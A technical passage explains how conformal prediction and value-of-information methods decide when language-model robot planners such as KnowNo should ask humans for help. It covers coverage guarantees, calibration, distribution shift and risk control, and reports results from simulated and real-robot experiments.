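For tasks with several acceptable answers, such as the choice between the Coke and the Sprite, Ren and colleagues calibrate on the acceptable option with the highest confidence, and the guarantee is that the set contains that option. In a plan with several steps, the guarantee applies only if the person chooses the highest-ranked acceptable option each time she is asked, so the robot lists the options in order of confidence. If she finds both drinks acceptable but picks the lower-ranked Sprite, the guarantee no longer covers the plan.

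Ren and colleagues add that KnowNo minimises human help, which they define as the average size of the prediction sets. The claim holds if the model's confidences equal the true probabilities. But set size is an imperfect measure of help, because the robot asks one question whether a set has two options or five. For example, two sets of two options lead to two questions, while a set of one and a set of five have a larger average size but lead to only one question.

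### Using one calibration set many times

The 90% in the coverage theorem is an average over both new cases and calibration sets. In practice, a developer collects one calibration set and uses it for months. If that set happens to contain many easy cases, q̂ will be too low for as long as the developer uses the set.

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give the distribution of the coverage that a fixed calibration set produces. Replace each score by the share of the population that scores no higher. If there are no ties, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The coverage is then the k-th smallest of n such numbers, where k is the position of q̂ in the sorted list, and this has a known distribution:

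coverage ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k)

For n = 99 and k = 90, the mean coverage is 90% and the standard deviation is 3 percentage points. About 6% of calibration sets would give coverage below 85%. With 1,000 cases, the standard deviation falls to about 1 point, and coverage typically lies between 88% and 92%. Angelopoulos and Bates consider about 1,000 cases enough for most purposes.

A developer who wants more certainty that her calibration set will give the promised coverage can calibrate at a stricter miss rate than the one she promises. KnowNo does this with 400 calibration cases, accepting a 1% risk that the set gives less coverage than promised. For a promised coverage of 90%, the threshold calculated from the Beta distribution is then the 374th smallest score instead of the 361st, and average coverage rises to 93.3%. The higher threshold also lets more options into the prediction sets, so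 the robot asks for help more often.

The correction requires independent draws from one population, a stronger condition than exchangeability, and applies only to split conformal prediction. The original version, *full* conformal prediction, has no separate calibration set and refits the model for every possible answer to each new case. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct an artificial score for the full version that, with ε = 0.1 and plenty of data, gives zero coverage for close to one data set in ten. Average coverage is still at least 90%, because coverage for the other data sets is high enough to compensate. Their example shows that the theorem for the full version does not rule out this behavior, but they don't suggest that ordinary scores behave this way.

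### Plans with several steps

A robot that sorts food makes a series of decisions, and a 90% guarantee for each decision is too weak for the whole series. If the misses were independent, five decisions at 90% each would have a 59% chance of including no misses. The decisions are also not exchangeable, because each action changes what the robot sees next.

Ren and colleagues deal with this by treating an entire plan as one case. The plan's confidence is the lowest confidence the model gives to the right action at any step. If these confidences are 0.70, 0.35 and 0.90, the plan has a confidence of 0.35 and a score of 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. They then compute q̂ from the scores of the calibration plans in the usual way.

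The robot can't score a new plan as a whole, because its later observations aren't available yet. But it can apply the same cut-off to each step as it comes, because the lowest confidence is at or above the cut-off exactly when every confidence is. For the plan above, a cut-off of 0.30 would include the right action in all three sets, while a cut-off of 0.40 would exclude it from the second. The probability that every set contains the right action is at least 1 − ε. If the person answers correctly, the robot gets the whole plan right with at least that probability too.

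After a wrong action, the robot may face situations unlike any in the calibration plans, which record only what it sees after correct actions. This does not weaken the guarantee, because by then the plan has already counted as a failure.

Longer plans need larger sets. If a plan has five independent steps, the sets must contain the right action 97.9% of the time at each step to contain it at all five steps 90% of the time. The cut-off for including an action therefore has to drop, and the robot asks more questions at every step, including the easy ones.

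More recent planners use the same method but are designed to ask fewer questions. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) uses the same lowest-confidence score and fine-tunes the language model so that fewer wrong actions pass the cut-off. It adds a penalty to the training loss when the right action and at least one wrong action are above the cut-off. The penalty is the amount by which the strongest wrong action exceeds the cut-off, so with a cut-off of 0.21, the metal bowl's 0.41 would incur a penalty of 0.20. If the right action is below the cut-off, there is almost no penalty, so the model first learns to find the right action. The coverage theorem assumes nothing about the model, so the guarantee still holds after fine-tuning, provided that the developer calibrates the finished model on fresh cases.

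### Coverage for groups and for single cases

The theorem guarantees *marginal coverage*, which is an average over everyone. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. If the prediction sets always contain the correct label for people in group A and never for people in group B, coverage is exactly 90%. That meets a 90% guarantee, but the sets are useless to anyone in group B. Hullman and colleagues found applied papers that nevertheless describe conformal sets as "personalized" or "individualized" measures of uncertainty.

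A patient would prefer *conditional coverage*, which means that the prediction set contains the true answer in at least 90% of cases exactly like hers. Hullman and colleagues credit Vovk (2012) and Barber and others (2021) with showing that no method can provide this without assumptions about the population. More precisely, without such assumptions a method can provide it only if its sets are uninformative. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this for inputs that vary continuously, so that no exact input occurs twice.

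The proof starts with one particular X-ray and any diagnosis, however absurd. It then uses an imaginary second population, identical to the real one except that one case in a million is a copy of this X-ray labelled with the absurd diagnosis. Everybody in the second population with exactly this X-ray has that diagnosis, so a method with 90% conditional coverage in every population must include it in the prediction set for this X-ray at least 90% of the time.

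Yet a calibration set of 99 cases from the second population has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a copy. Without a copy, the data look just like data from the real population. So the method must also include the absurd diagnosis at least 89.99% of the time in the real population, and making the copies rarer brings this figure arbitrarily close to 90%. The same argument applies to every diagnosis, so with five possible diagnoses, the average set must contain at least 4.5, the same as with random scores.

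The result rules out a guarantee of conditional coverage that holds in every population. A method may still come close to conditional coverage in a particular population if the model is good, but a developer has to check how close.

A developer can achieve coverage for each group by splitting the calibration set by group and computing a separate q̂ for each. The rank argument then applies within each group. A similar method works for labels. If a hospital wants 95% coverage both among patients who have cancer and among those who don't, it can compute one threshold from the calibration cases with cancer and another from those without. For a new patient, it compares the score for "cancer" with the first threshold and the score for "no cancer" with the second.

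Guaranteeing coverage for each group separately requires more data. If the target is 90% and a group makes up 10% of 1,000 calibration cases, its threshold is based on only 100 cases, and the standard deviation of its coverage is about 3 percentage points instead of 1. A group with eight cases gets sets that contain every possible answer. The developer also has to fix the groups before looking at the calibration data, and the guarantee does not extend to smaller groups within them. For example, in a population with equal numbers of young women, old women, young men and old men, coverage could be 100% for young women and old men but 80% for the other two groups. Coverage would still be exactly 90% for women, for men, for the young and for the old.

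### Errors when the system acts alone

For a system that asks for help, the cases with singletons are an especially important group, because nobody checks its choice on them. It is tempting to conclude from 90% coverage that the system is right 90% of the time when it acts alone. The theorem does not imply this. Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases as follows:

| | Cases | Set contains the label | Set misses the label |
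|---|---|---|---|
| The system asks | 800 | 760 | 40 |
| The system acts alone | 200 | 140 | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |

Coverage is 90%. If the person it asks always answers correctly, the system also completes 90% of its tasks. But when it acts alone, it is wrong in 60 of 200 cases, or 30%.

An overconfident model can easily produce this pattern. On cases that are hard for it, the model spreads its confidence over several options, and the set usually contains the right one. On another kind of case, it gives 0.95 to a wrong answer, which leaves at most 0.05 for the right one, and the set is a singleton containing the wrong answer.

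The two kinds of miss also have different consequences, although both count equally as failures under the completion guarantee. In the 40 cases where the system asked, the person can see that the right option is missing and stop the robot. In the other 60, the robot has already put the metal bowl in the microwave without asking.

Coverage does give a weak limit on the error rate among singletons. Even if every miss fell on a singleton, the rate could not exceed

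ε / (share of cases with singletons)

which is 0.1 / 0.2 = 50% in the example. For a system that acts alone on 90% of cases, the limit is 11%. So the less often a system acts alone, the less its coverage says about how well it does so.

Calibrating the singletons separately would not be a simple fix. Whether a case has a singleton depends on q̂, so a new threshold for these cases would change which cases have singletons. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend at least measuring coverage separately for each set size and reporting the lowest figure. In the table, that would be 70%, compared with 95% for the cases with questions.

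They also describe a way to guarantee accuracy on the cases a system answers, which is the aim of selective classification. The developer starts with a high confidence threshold, counts the errors on the calibration cases above it, and computes an upper confidence limit for the error rate. She then repeats this with lower thresholds, stopping before the limit exceeds ε. The error rate among answered cases is then at most ε, with probability 1 − δ over the calibration set.

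This too requires enough data at the top of the range. Even if the model makes no errors there, bringing the limit below 10% with δ = 0.1 takes 22 calibration cases above the threshold. For a poor model there may be no threshold that works, and the system would then have to ask a human about every case.

### When new cases differ from the calibration set

All these guarantees assume that new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. For KnowNo, Ren and colleagues generated the calibration scenarios at random from their own lists of objects, goals and phrasings. The guarantee therefore does not cover a household that keeps other things on the counter or words its requests differently.

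Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a system that predicts diseases from MRI scans. The calibration set is half infants and half adults, but once the system is deployed, 95% of its patients are adults. If coverage is 94% for infants and 86% for adults, it averages 90% on the calibration set but only 86.4% after deployment.

If the developer knows how the mix has changed, she can correct for it by weighting each calibration case by its group's share of the new population divided by that group's share of the old one. An infant's weight is 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.1, and an adult's is 0.95 / 0.50 = 1.9. She adds up the weights, starting from the smallest score, until she reaches 90% of the total (including the new case's weight), instead of counting up to the 90th score. The threshold then depends almost entirely on the adults, and coverage is at least 90% again.

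This weighting reduces the effective number of cases, which is usually calculated as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For 50 infants and 50 adults this gives 100² / 181, or about 55 cases instead of 100, so coverage varies more from one calibration set to the next. If the new case belongs to a type that was very rare in the calibration set, its own weight may exceed 10% of the total. The prediction set then contains every option, so the system asks a human.

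Reweighting also requires that the probability of each label for a given input stays the same. It cannot help if a user who used to want the yellow block on the left of the bowl now wants it on the right, because the scene and the instruction look the same as before. It also cannot help if the developer doesn't know what has changed.

For gradual changes, a developer can give recent cases more weight than old ones. Angelopoulos and Bates present a theorem for this situation. Let dᵢ measure how far the distribution of calibration case i is from that of the new case, on a scale from 0 to 1. Coverage is then at least

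1 − ε − 2 · (w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ)

where w₁, …, wₙ are the weights, scaled so that together with the new case's own weight they add up to 1. If the developer uses the latest 99 cases with equal weights, and each is at a distance of 0.02, the guaranteed coverage falls from 90% to about 86%. A shorter window would contain fewer outdated cases but make q̂ less stable. In practice, nobody knows the distances. Angelopoulos and Bates applied a moving window to weather forecasts and found that coverage recovered quickly after an abrupt change, but they say that they could not compute a formal bound.

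Online methods do without the distances. As Hullman and colleagues describe them, they adjust the threshold after observing whether recent sets missed the label. A simple rule of this kind changes q̂ after every case to

q̂ + η · (miss − ε)

where "miss" is 1 if the set left out the label and 0 if it didn't, and η is a small step size. With η = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, a miss raises q̂ by 0.045 and a hit lowers it by 0.005.

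Under this rule, the average miss rate over T cases differs from ε by at most (1 + η) / (ηT), which is about 2 percentage points after 1,000 cases. This holds for any sequence of cases, even if they are not exchangeable. The changes in q̂ add up to η times the difference between the number of misses and εT, and this total is bounded because q̂ stays near the range from 0 to 1. When q̂ is above 1, the sets contain everything, so there are no misses and q̂ falls. When q̂ is below 0, the sets are empty, so every case is a miss and q̂ rises.

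In return, the user gets no guarantee about any particular case or week. The average coverage could be right because the sets included every possible answer for months and then repeatedly left out the correct one.

The rule also needs the label of every case, but a system that asks for help, like the queueing system of Saketos and colleagues, often learns the right answer only for the cases it refers to a person. In the table above, the system would observe 40 misses in 800 questions, a rate of 5%. That is below the target of 10%, so the rule would lower q̂ and make the sets smaller. The system would then act alone more often, even though it is already wrong in 30% of the cases it handles alone. To avoid this, it would also have to ask about some of its singletons.

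## When a question is worth its cost

A robot that asks for help whenever its prediction set contains anything other than exactly one option does not account for how much harm a mistake would do or how much trouble the question causes. An older rule from decision theory accounts for both. The *value of information* is the expected gain from deciding after an answer rather than before it, and under this rule a system asks only if that gain outweighs the trouble of asking. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, trace the principle to a 1961 book by Raiffa and Schlaifer and apply it to language models that act for users.

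In terms of losses, the definition is

value of information = L_now − L_after

where L_now is the lowest expected loss the system can achieve by acting at once. To get L_after, take each possible answer, find the lowest expected loss once the system has heard it, and average these losses using the probabilities of the answers. If the probabilities are right, the value is never negative, because the system can always ignore an answer. It is zero if no answer would change what the system does.

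### Soup and microwave

Suppose a robot has to fetch a bowl for soup, and the user is equally likely to want the blue one or the white one. Bringing the wrong bowl would be a small nuisance, with a loss of 1, but she is on the phone, and interrupting her has a loss of 2. If the robot picks a bowl without asking, its expected loss is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Asking would remove that loss if she always answers correctly, so the question is worth 0.5. This is less than the loss of 2 from interrupting her, so the robot should just pick a bowl. With the cut-off of 0.21 used earlier, however, the prediction set contains both bowls, so the robot interrupts her.

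Now the robot has to heat the soup. Two bowls look alike, but one is plastic and the other is metal. The robot gives a probability of 0.97 that the left-hand bowl is the plastic one. A wrong pick could start a fire, with a loss of 1,000, so acting at once has an expected loss of 0.03 × 1,000 = 30. Asking has a loss of 2, so it is a much better choice. But the right-hand bowl's probability of 0.03 is below the cut-off, so the prediction set contains only the left-hand bowl, and the robot switches on the microwave without asking.

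No single cut-off gets both cases right. The cut-off would have to be 0.03 or lower to include both bowls in the microwave case, but then the robot would also ask about the soup. A developer could calibrate dangerous tasks separately, with a smaller ε. If she chose 0.001, she would need at least 999 dangerous calibration cases to get a finite threshold. She would also have to decide which tasks are dangerous, which is already a rough judgement about losses.

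When the person is always right, the value of information gives the same kind of threshold as the deferral rule with costs. The system asks if p is below 1 minus the ratio of the question's cost to an error's cost. The threshold is −1 for the soup, so the robot never asks, and 0.998 for the microwave, so it asks.

Suppose instead that the person misidentifies the plastic bowl 5% of the time. The probability that she correctly says it is the right-hand one is 0.03 × 0.95 = 0.0285, and the probability that she says so by mistake is 0.97 × 0.05 = 0.0485. A mistake is more likely, so the robot should choose the left bowl whatever she answers, and the question is worth nothing. If the robot always obeyed her, its expected loss would rise from 30 to 50. With an error rate of 1%, the question would be worth 20.

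### Estimating the value with a language model

Dong and colleagues have a language model do this calculation during a conversation. The model assigns probabilities to the things the user might want, predicts the possible replies to each candidate question, and updates those probabilities for each reply. It then asks the question with the largest net gain, or acts if no question has a positive one.

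One test combined an animal-guessing task, with a reward of 1, and a disease-diagnosis task, with a reward of 10. At the same cost per question, the model kept asking about the disease for several rounds after a rule based on confidence alone would have stopped. Dong and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of the 20 combinations of task, model and cost.

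The method did not always score highest. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on the mixed game, it scored 5.01 at a cost of 0.05 per question, against 3.65 for the best alternative, but at a cost of 0.10 it lost, 1.38 to 2.28. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, when never asking would have scored 0. If the model's probabilities are accurate, asking only when the expected net gain is positive can't do worse on average than never asking. So unless the result was sampling noise, the model must have overestimated the value of its questions. Its probabilities were also less well calibrated for diagnosis, where the stakes were higher, than for animals.

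### Limiting the expected loss

Conformal methods can take some account of stakes. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, replace the miss rate with an expected loss. The developer chooses a loss that never exceeds some maximum B, and a setting λ that makes the sets larger as it rises. Larger sets must never increase the loss. Given a limit α on the expected loss, the method picks the smallest λ for which

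(total loss on the n calibration cases + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The proof extends the rank argument for coverage. If the new case's loss were known too, we could choose the smallest λ that keeps the average loss over all n + 1 cases within α. Because the cases are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss would also be within α. In practice the new loss is unknown, so the method uses the largest possible loss, B, in its place. This can only make λ larger, and a larger λ never increases the loss, so the bound still holds. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the formula gives ordinary split conformal prediction.

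In one test, the loss was the share of a gut polyp's pixels that a model failed to mark. With 1,000 calibration images and a limit of 0.1 on the average loss, the loss averaged 0.0987 over 1,000 random splits of the data.

The method works with any family of sets that grow with λ, so a developer could make the sets depend on how harmful each mistake would be. For example, she could always keep the most likely option and add another only if its confidence times the harm of wrongly leaving it out exceeds a cut-off. The second soup bowl scores 0.5 and the right-hand microwave bowl scores 30, so any cut-off between them gives the correct decision in both cases. The limit on expected loss would hold even if the confidences were poor but, like coverage, it is an average over cases and calibration sets.

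Higher stakes require more calibration data because the formula includes B, the largest possible loss. If the worst mistake has a loss of 1,000 and the limit is 2, at least 499 calibration cases are needed before any setting other than the most cautious one can qualify, even if every calibration loss is zero. The loss must also be known. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026), one of several successors to *Conformal Risk Control*, gives a way to improve any valid method of this type. It still requires that the loss be known and bounded and that the most cautious action always meet the limit.

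A larger problem is that the loss cannot include a penalty for asking. Larger sets lead to fewer mistakes but more questions, so a loss that counted both could rise or fall as λ increases. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their method can fail almost completely with such a loss, giving an expected loss arbitrarily close to B. They fix this by replacing the loss at each setting with the highest loss at that setting or any more cautious one. But the robot always asks at the most cautious setting, so the replacement loss could never fall below the penalty for one question.

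*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) gives guarantees that do not need the loss to fall steadily. They depend on stability, meaning how much the result changes when one case enters or leaves the calibration data. For selective classification, the guarantee can be only slightly weaker. If the error limit is 10%, there are 999 calibration cases, and removing one case moves the threshold by at most five places in the ranking on average, the guaranteed accuracy on answered cases is 89.1% instead of 90%. For general losses between 0 and 1, with 1,000 cases and 101 candidate settings, the expected loss may exceed its limit by about 0.075. On a scale where the worst outcome has a loss of 1,000, that excess is 75, which is more than the entire expected loss from the microwave. This general result also requires a setting with zero loss, and always asking does not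 meet that requirement if questions themselves add to the loss.

### Guarding against the worst case

Risk control leaves open how someone should act on a prediction set. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, answer this for a cautious decision maker, who wants a level of payoff she can count on with probability 1 − ε, known in finance as the value at risk. They prove that if she knows only the set and its marginal coverage, and ε is below 0.5, her best policy is to choose the action whose worst payoff over the options in the set is highest. Best here means that no other policy does better against the least favourable population that fits the coverage guarantee.

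They tested this on chest X-rays with the following payoffs:

| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

If the set contains pneumonia and COVID-19, the worst payoffs are 0, 3, 3 and 7, so the doctor should order more tests.

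Kiyani and colleagues also prove that this decision maker loses nothing by using sets instead of full probabilities, provided the sets are designed for her payoffs. A single cut-off on a confidence score does not always produce the best sets. Their algorithm builds such sets from any model and keeps the coverage guarantee.

In the soup case, the cautious rule works well if asking is one of the robot's actions. The penalty is 1 for a wrong bowl and 2 for a question, so picking a bowl has the better worst case. The rule doesn't help in the microwave case, because the set contains only the left bowl and nothing can go wrong within that set. With ε at 0.05, value at risk leaves out the worst 5% of the distribution, so a 3% chance of fire doesn't affect it, even if the penalty for a fire is a million.

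On the X-rays, Kiyani and colleagues compared their method with a policy that maximised expected payoff using calibrated probabilities. That policy had the highest average payoff, but it chose no action for over 60% of patients with COVID-19. Their method reduced that share to below 10% at ε = 0.02, with an average payoff less than 5% lower.

This is a real improvement, but much of the problem comes from the values in the table. For a COVID-19 patient, doing nothing scores 8 points less than testing, and for a healthy person, testing scores 6 points less than doing nothing. If those are the only two possibilities, maximising expected payoff means sending a patient home once the chance that she is healthy exceeds 57%. If the table gave −100 for a missed case of COVID-19, that threshold would rise to 95%. A hospital that finds the 60% figure shocking probably disagrees with the table's values.

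### What a person can do with a set

There is definite advice on how a cautious decision maker should use a prediction set, but none for one who wants the best result on average. Hullman and colleagues explain why by comparing sets with calibrated probabilities. They measure information by how much it lowers an ideal decision maker's expected loss, compared with knowing only how common each condition is. With calibrated probabilities, she can multiply each payoff by its probability, add up the results for each action, and choose the action with the highest total. Two doctors with different payoffs can use the same probabilities. A set doesn't show which of its members are more likely, so neither doctor can weight her payoffs this way.

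(The argument for probabilities assumes that the doctor knows nothing relevant that the model doesn't. If she has talked to the patient, a probability calibrated only on the image may lead her to a worse decision than her own judgement would.)

Hullman and colleagues list several strategies that a person might follow with a set. Suppose the set is again pneumonia and COVID-19, with 90% coverage and the payoffs above. At this clinic, 60% of patients are normal, 25% have pneumonia, 5% have COVID-19 and 10% have lung opacity. Among past patients with this set, 70% turned out to have COVID-19, 25% pneumonia and 5% nothing.

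| Strategy | Pneumonia | COVID-19 | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the past record of this set | 25% | 70% | Quarantine |
| Start from how common each condition is, and give the set 90% in total | 75% | 15% | Antibiotics |
| Treat everything in the set as equally likely | 50% | 50% | More tests |
| Guard against the worst case in the set | not used | not used | More tests |

Four doctors with the same set and the same payoffs would thus choose three different treatments. Using the past record gives the best average result possible from the sets alone, but few doctors have such a record, and the coverage guarantee matters only indirectly to those who do. Starting from how common the conditions are looks reasonable, but a doctor who does so is treating marginal coverage as a guarantee about this particular set. People may also use a set to check a diagnosis they have already made, to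 limit the possibilities they consider, or as a hint about similar conditions outside it. Experiments are needed to find out which of these people actually do.

### Predicting whether help would help

Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, base the decision to ask on how useful help would be rather than on how uncertain the system is. They define the value of support as the probability that help would materially improve the system's output. This value is low when the available person could not help, even if the system is very unsure. They aim to ask as rarely as possible while limiting the *missed-support error*, the share of cases where help would have improved the output but the system acted alone. They prove that the best policy is to ask when the value of support is above a threshold.

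The system learns whether help was useful only when it asks for it, and the same gap in feedback can distort an online conformal threshold. The 2026 algorithm therefore asks at random in a small share of the cases below the threshold. If that share is one in ten, each such case counts ten times in the updates, to stand in for those the system did not check. The resulting bound on missed support holds without any assumption about where the cases come from, but it is loose. With one random question in ten, a step size of 0.05 and 1,000 cases in which help would have been useful, the bound at 95% confidence exceeds the target by 0.69. Reducing the excess to 0.05 takes about 145,000 such cases. In tests on four tasks, the error settled near its target much sooner.

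For each case, the method counts only whether help improves the output, not by how much, and it measures cost as the number of requests. Help would correct the robot's choice of soup bowl with probability 0.5 and its choice of microwave bowl with probability 0.03, so the policy would ask about the soup first. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues note that improvement could instead be graded and that costs could vary between cases, but they leave both to future work.

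### The numbers the calculation needs

A defender of conformal prediction can fairly reply that the argument about the microwave depends entirely on the probability of 0.03. At 0.002, asking and not asking would be equally good, and below that the robot should not ask. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate on such cases is below 0.002, a developer would need about 1,500 of them without an error. Hullman and colleagues also cite a result that the data needed for full calibration grows exponentially with the number of options, a difficulty that conformal prediction avoids because its coverage does not depend on calibration.

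The calculation also needs the figure of 1,000. Basic conformal prediction needs no losses, but Dong and colleagues set their rewards by hand. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, who constructed their X-ray payoffs with the help of an AI system, describe the effect of a wrong payoff table as an open question. Hullman and colleagues call for better ways of finding out what decision makers want, since methods that use a loss function take that function as given.

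The reply is a good reason to distrust a precise-looking value of information, but a weaker reason to ignore stakes, because a rough estimate is often enough. The robot should ask about the microwave whether we assign the fire a loss of 100 or 10,000. Somebody also has to choose ε, and a developer who sets it at 0.1 for every task accepts the same miss rate for choosing a soup bowl as for a task that could start a fire.

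Rough estimates may not help with value-laden ambiguity, because the robot's action can depend on whose losses it counts, even when it shouldn't ask in either case. Suppose the robot is 97% sure the user wants the box of letters thrown away. If it counts only her losses, and a wrong guess would be a loss of 5, asking is worth 0.15. That is less than the loss from interrupting her, so the robot throws the letters away without asking. If it counts only her brother's losses, and destroying the letters would be a loss of 1,000 to him and keeping them no loss, it should keep them whatever she says. Asking her is then worth nothing, so the robot keeps the letters without asking.

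The framework can handle one person's unknown preference because she can reveal it, as users did with their tastes in flights in one of Dong and colleagues' tests. But her answers can't reveal how much her brother's wishes should count against hers. Letting people write their own requirements solves only part of this problem. In *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026), users define what counts as harm, such as the system dropping the correct answer after the person has proposed it twice in a row, but the algorithm checks each rule against a correct answer that it receives after the conversation ends.

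## Tests on robots that ask for help

A robot needs a list of options and a score for each before it can apply a conformal cut-off. Afterwards it has to carry out the option it chose, and somebody has to answer its questions. Ren and colleagues describe their planner, KnowNo, as the first to use conformal prediction for planning with a language model. Several later robot studies keep KnowNo's overall design and change one part.

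### How KnowNo gets its scores

KnowNo's language model works from text, which describes the scene and gives the user's instruction. In one kitchen scene there is a Coke, a bottle of unsweetened tea and a Pepsi on the counter, and the user says "Put the Coke in the drawer please." The planner then goes through four steps:

1. The language model writes four possible next actions, following a few worked examples in its prompt.
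2. The planner adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the five.
3. It labels them A to E and asks the language model for the letter of the correct one. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the planner uses the probabilities of the five letters as scores.
4. It applies the calibrated cut-off, and the robot asks unless exactly one option is left.

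Another scene contains an apple and a dirty sponge, and the user says, "It is rotten. Can you dispose of it?" The model gives 0.56 to putting the apple in the compost bin and 0.20 to putting the sponge in the landfill bin, and the other three options share 0.24. With the cut-off of 0.21 used earlier, the robot would compost the apple without asking.

### Blocks and bowls in a simulator

Ren and colleagues first tested KnowNo on a simulated robot arm with three blocks and three bowls. They started from a clear goal and made the instruction less clear in one of three ways: an odd name for an object ("receptacle" for a bowl), a vague number ("a few blocks") or a vague position ("next to the green bowl"). The language model was PaLM-2L, Google's 2023 model. They computed the cut-off from 400 calibration cases and ran 200 trials of each method in each setting.

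The closest baseline, Simple Set, uses the same scores without calibration. It adds options to the set, starting with the highest score, until their total passes 1 − ε, treating the scores as true probabilities. Other baselines prompt the language model to list the plausible options or to state whether it is certain.

With a target success rate of 85%, KnowNo came closest overall, and the other methods missed the target by more as the instructions became vaguer. When the model listed the plausible options itself, it succeeded in only 35% of the trials with vague positions. KnowNo also needed less help than Simple Set to reach the same success rate, up to 24% less at some rates.

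Another competing method asked the model the same question 20 times, with different worked examples, and scored each option by how often the model chose it. It did well when the target success rate was low. On some scenes, though, the model never chose the right option, which therefore scored zero, and beyond a certain point asking for help more often no longer raised the success rate.

The detour through letters avoids a problem with length. A language model can also score a whole sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its words, but then long sentences lose. If every word has a probability of 0.9, a sentence of 8 words scores 0.43 and one of 14 words scores 0.23, whatever the merits of the two actions. Ren and colleagues tried conformal prediction with sentence scores, with and without a correction for length. In every setting the robot asked more often for the same target of 85%:

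| What was vague | Help rate, letter scores | Help rate, sentence scores | Help rate, sentence scores corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the object | 18% | 32% | 36% |
| Position | 69% | 82% | 88% |
| Number | 79% | 100% | 100% |

Performance dropped most on tasks with vague numbers, because their options differed most in length (naming one bowl takes fewer words than naming three). Since correcting for length did not help, Ren and colleagues suspect that the multiple-choice format also makes the model's confidence more accurate.

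### Sorting food for an invented person

In the next test, a real robot arm sorted toy food according to the tastes of a person invented by Ren and colleagues. This person liked 14 of the 28 items, including celery, eggs and pears, and disliked the other 14, including donuts, pizza and mangoes. The robot had to put liked food on a blue plate and disliked food on a green one, but its prompt revealed only ten of the 28 tastes. A language model can guess many of the others because the person mostly prefers healthy food. The dislike of mangoes doesn't fit that pattern, so the robot had to ask about them or get them wrong.

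"Human preference" in this test therefore means a fixed list that the experimenters wrote in advance, and every question about it had one right answer. Ren and colleagues say on their project page that the guarantee depends on the person "truthfully providing help". In this test, an answer is truthful if it matches the list.

They also avoided putting the peanut butter and the meat patty on the table together, because the robot's object detector often confused dark items like these.

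The last hardware test of any size took place in a real office kitchen, with a robot on wheels and a single decision per task. Here are the results of both:

| Test | Planner | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Help rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, target 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, target 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
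| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Asking for help raised the share of correct plans by 35 percentage points in the food trials and by 25 in the kitchen trials. But the robot asked at least one question in 92% of the food trials, so a user could seldom have left it to work alone.

Simple Set matches KnowNo's share of correct plans because Ren and colleagues tuned its nominal target, a step that KnowNo's calibration makes unnecessary. For the food task, they had to set the target at 58% to get 76% of plans correct. A developer who wanted 75% and entered that number would have had a robot that asked for help at 87% of steps.

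Each method had 50 food trials, so the margin of error around 76% is about 12 percentage points either way. The results are consistent with the guarantee, but there were too few trials to detect a modest shortfall.

### Correct plans and completed tasks

In the kitchen, KnowNo chose correctly in 87% of trials, just above its target, but completed only 76% of tasks. If a task could succeed only after a correct plan, about one in eight correct plans failed when the robot tried to carry them out. The guarantee does not cover perception or execution, which Ren and colleagues name as its main limitation.

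A user who wants 85% of her tasks done would need correct plans 97% of the time with this arm, because 0.97 × 0.87 is about 0.85. She would have to set a much smaller ε, and the robot would ask many more questions. Asking more could not raise the completion rate above 87%, because the arm would complete only that share of tasks even if every plan were correct.

For most kitchen tasks, the robot used a general control program that worked directly from what the robot observed. For a few hard tasks, including putting the plastic bowl in the microwave, Ren and colleagues assumed that the positions of the objects were known and scripted the movement.

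The researchers also tested KnowNo's kitchen decisions, without a robot, on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. GPT-3.5 had a marked bias towards the letters D and E and against A and B. As the theorem predicts for a poor model, KnowNo still chose correctly in 87% of cases, but it asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

The kitchen scenes also include a real example of the weakness in singletons. A Sprite, a bag of chips and a Coke are on the counter, there are two drawers, and the instruction is "Put the soda in the drawer." KnowNo's set held only one option, the Coke in the top drawer, so the robot did not ask. This happened to be what the imaginary user wanted. Ren and colleagues attribute the single option to the language model's bias towards top drawers. For instructions of this type, they had chosen the intended drawer at random with equal probability. A robot that always picks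 the top drawer without asking will therefore be wrong half the time on such requests, even when coverage across all the kitchen scenes is 85%.

Other answers depended on the experimenters' judgement. When the user asked for a healthy snack, the experimenters counted the apple and the multigrain chips as correct but not the rice chips. Many people would judge these snacks differently, and coverage measures agreement with the experimenters' judgement.

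### Over-asking and over-stepping

A success rate and a help rate do not reveal whether a robot asks at the right moments. A robot that asks about clear instructions and guesses at vague ones could have the same two figures as a robot that does the opposite. Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024), in *Introspective Planning*, therefore proposed separate measures for the two mistakes:

over-ask rate = clear instructions on which the robot asks / all clear instructions

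over-step rate = wrong choices made without asking / all choices made without asking

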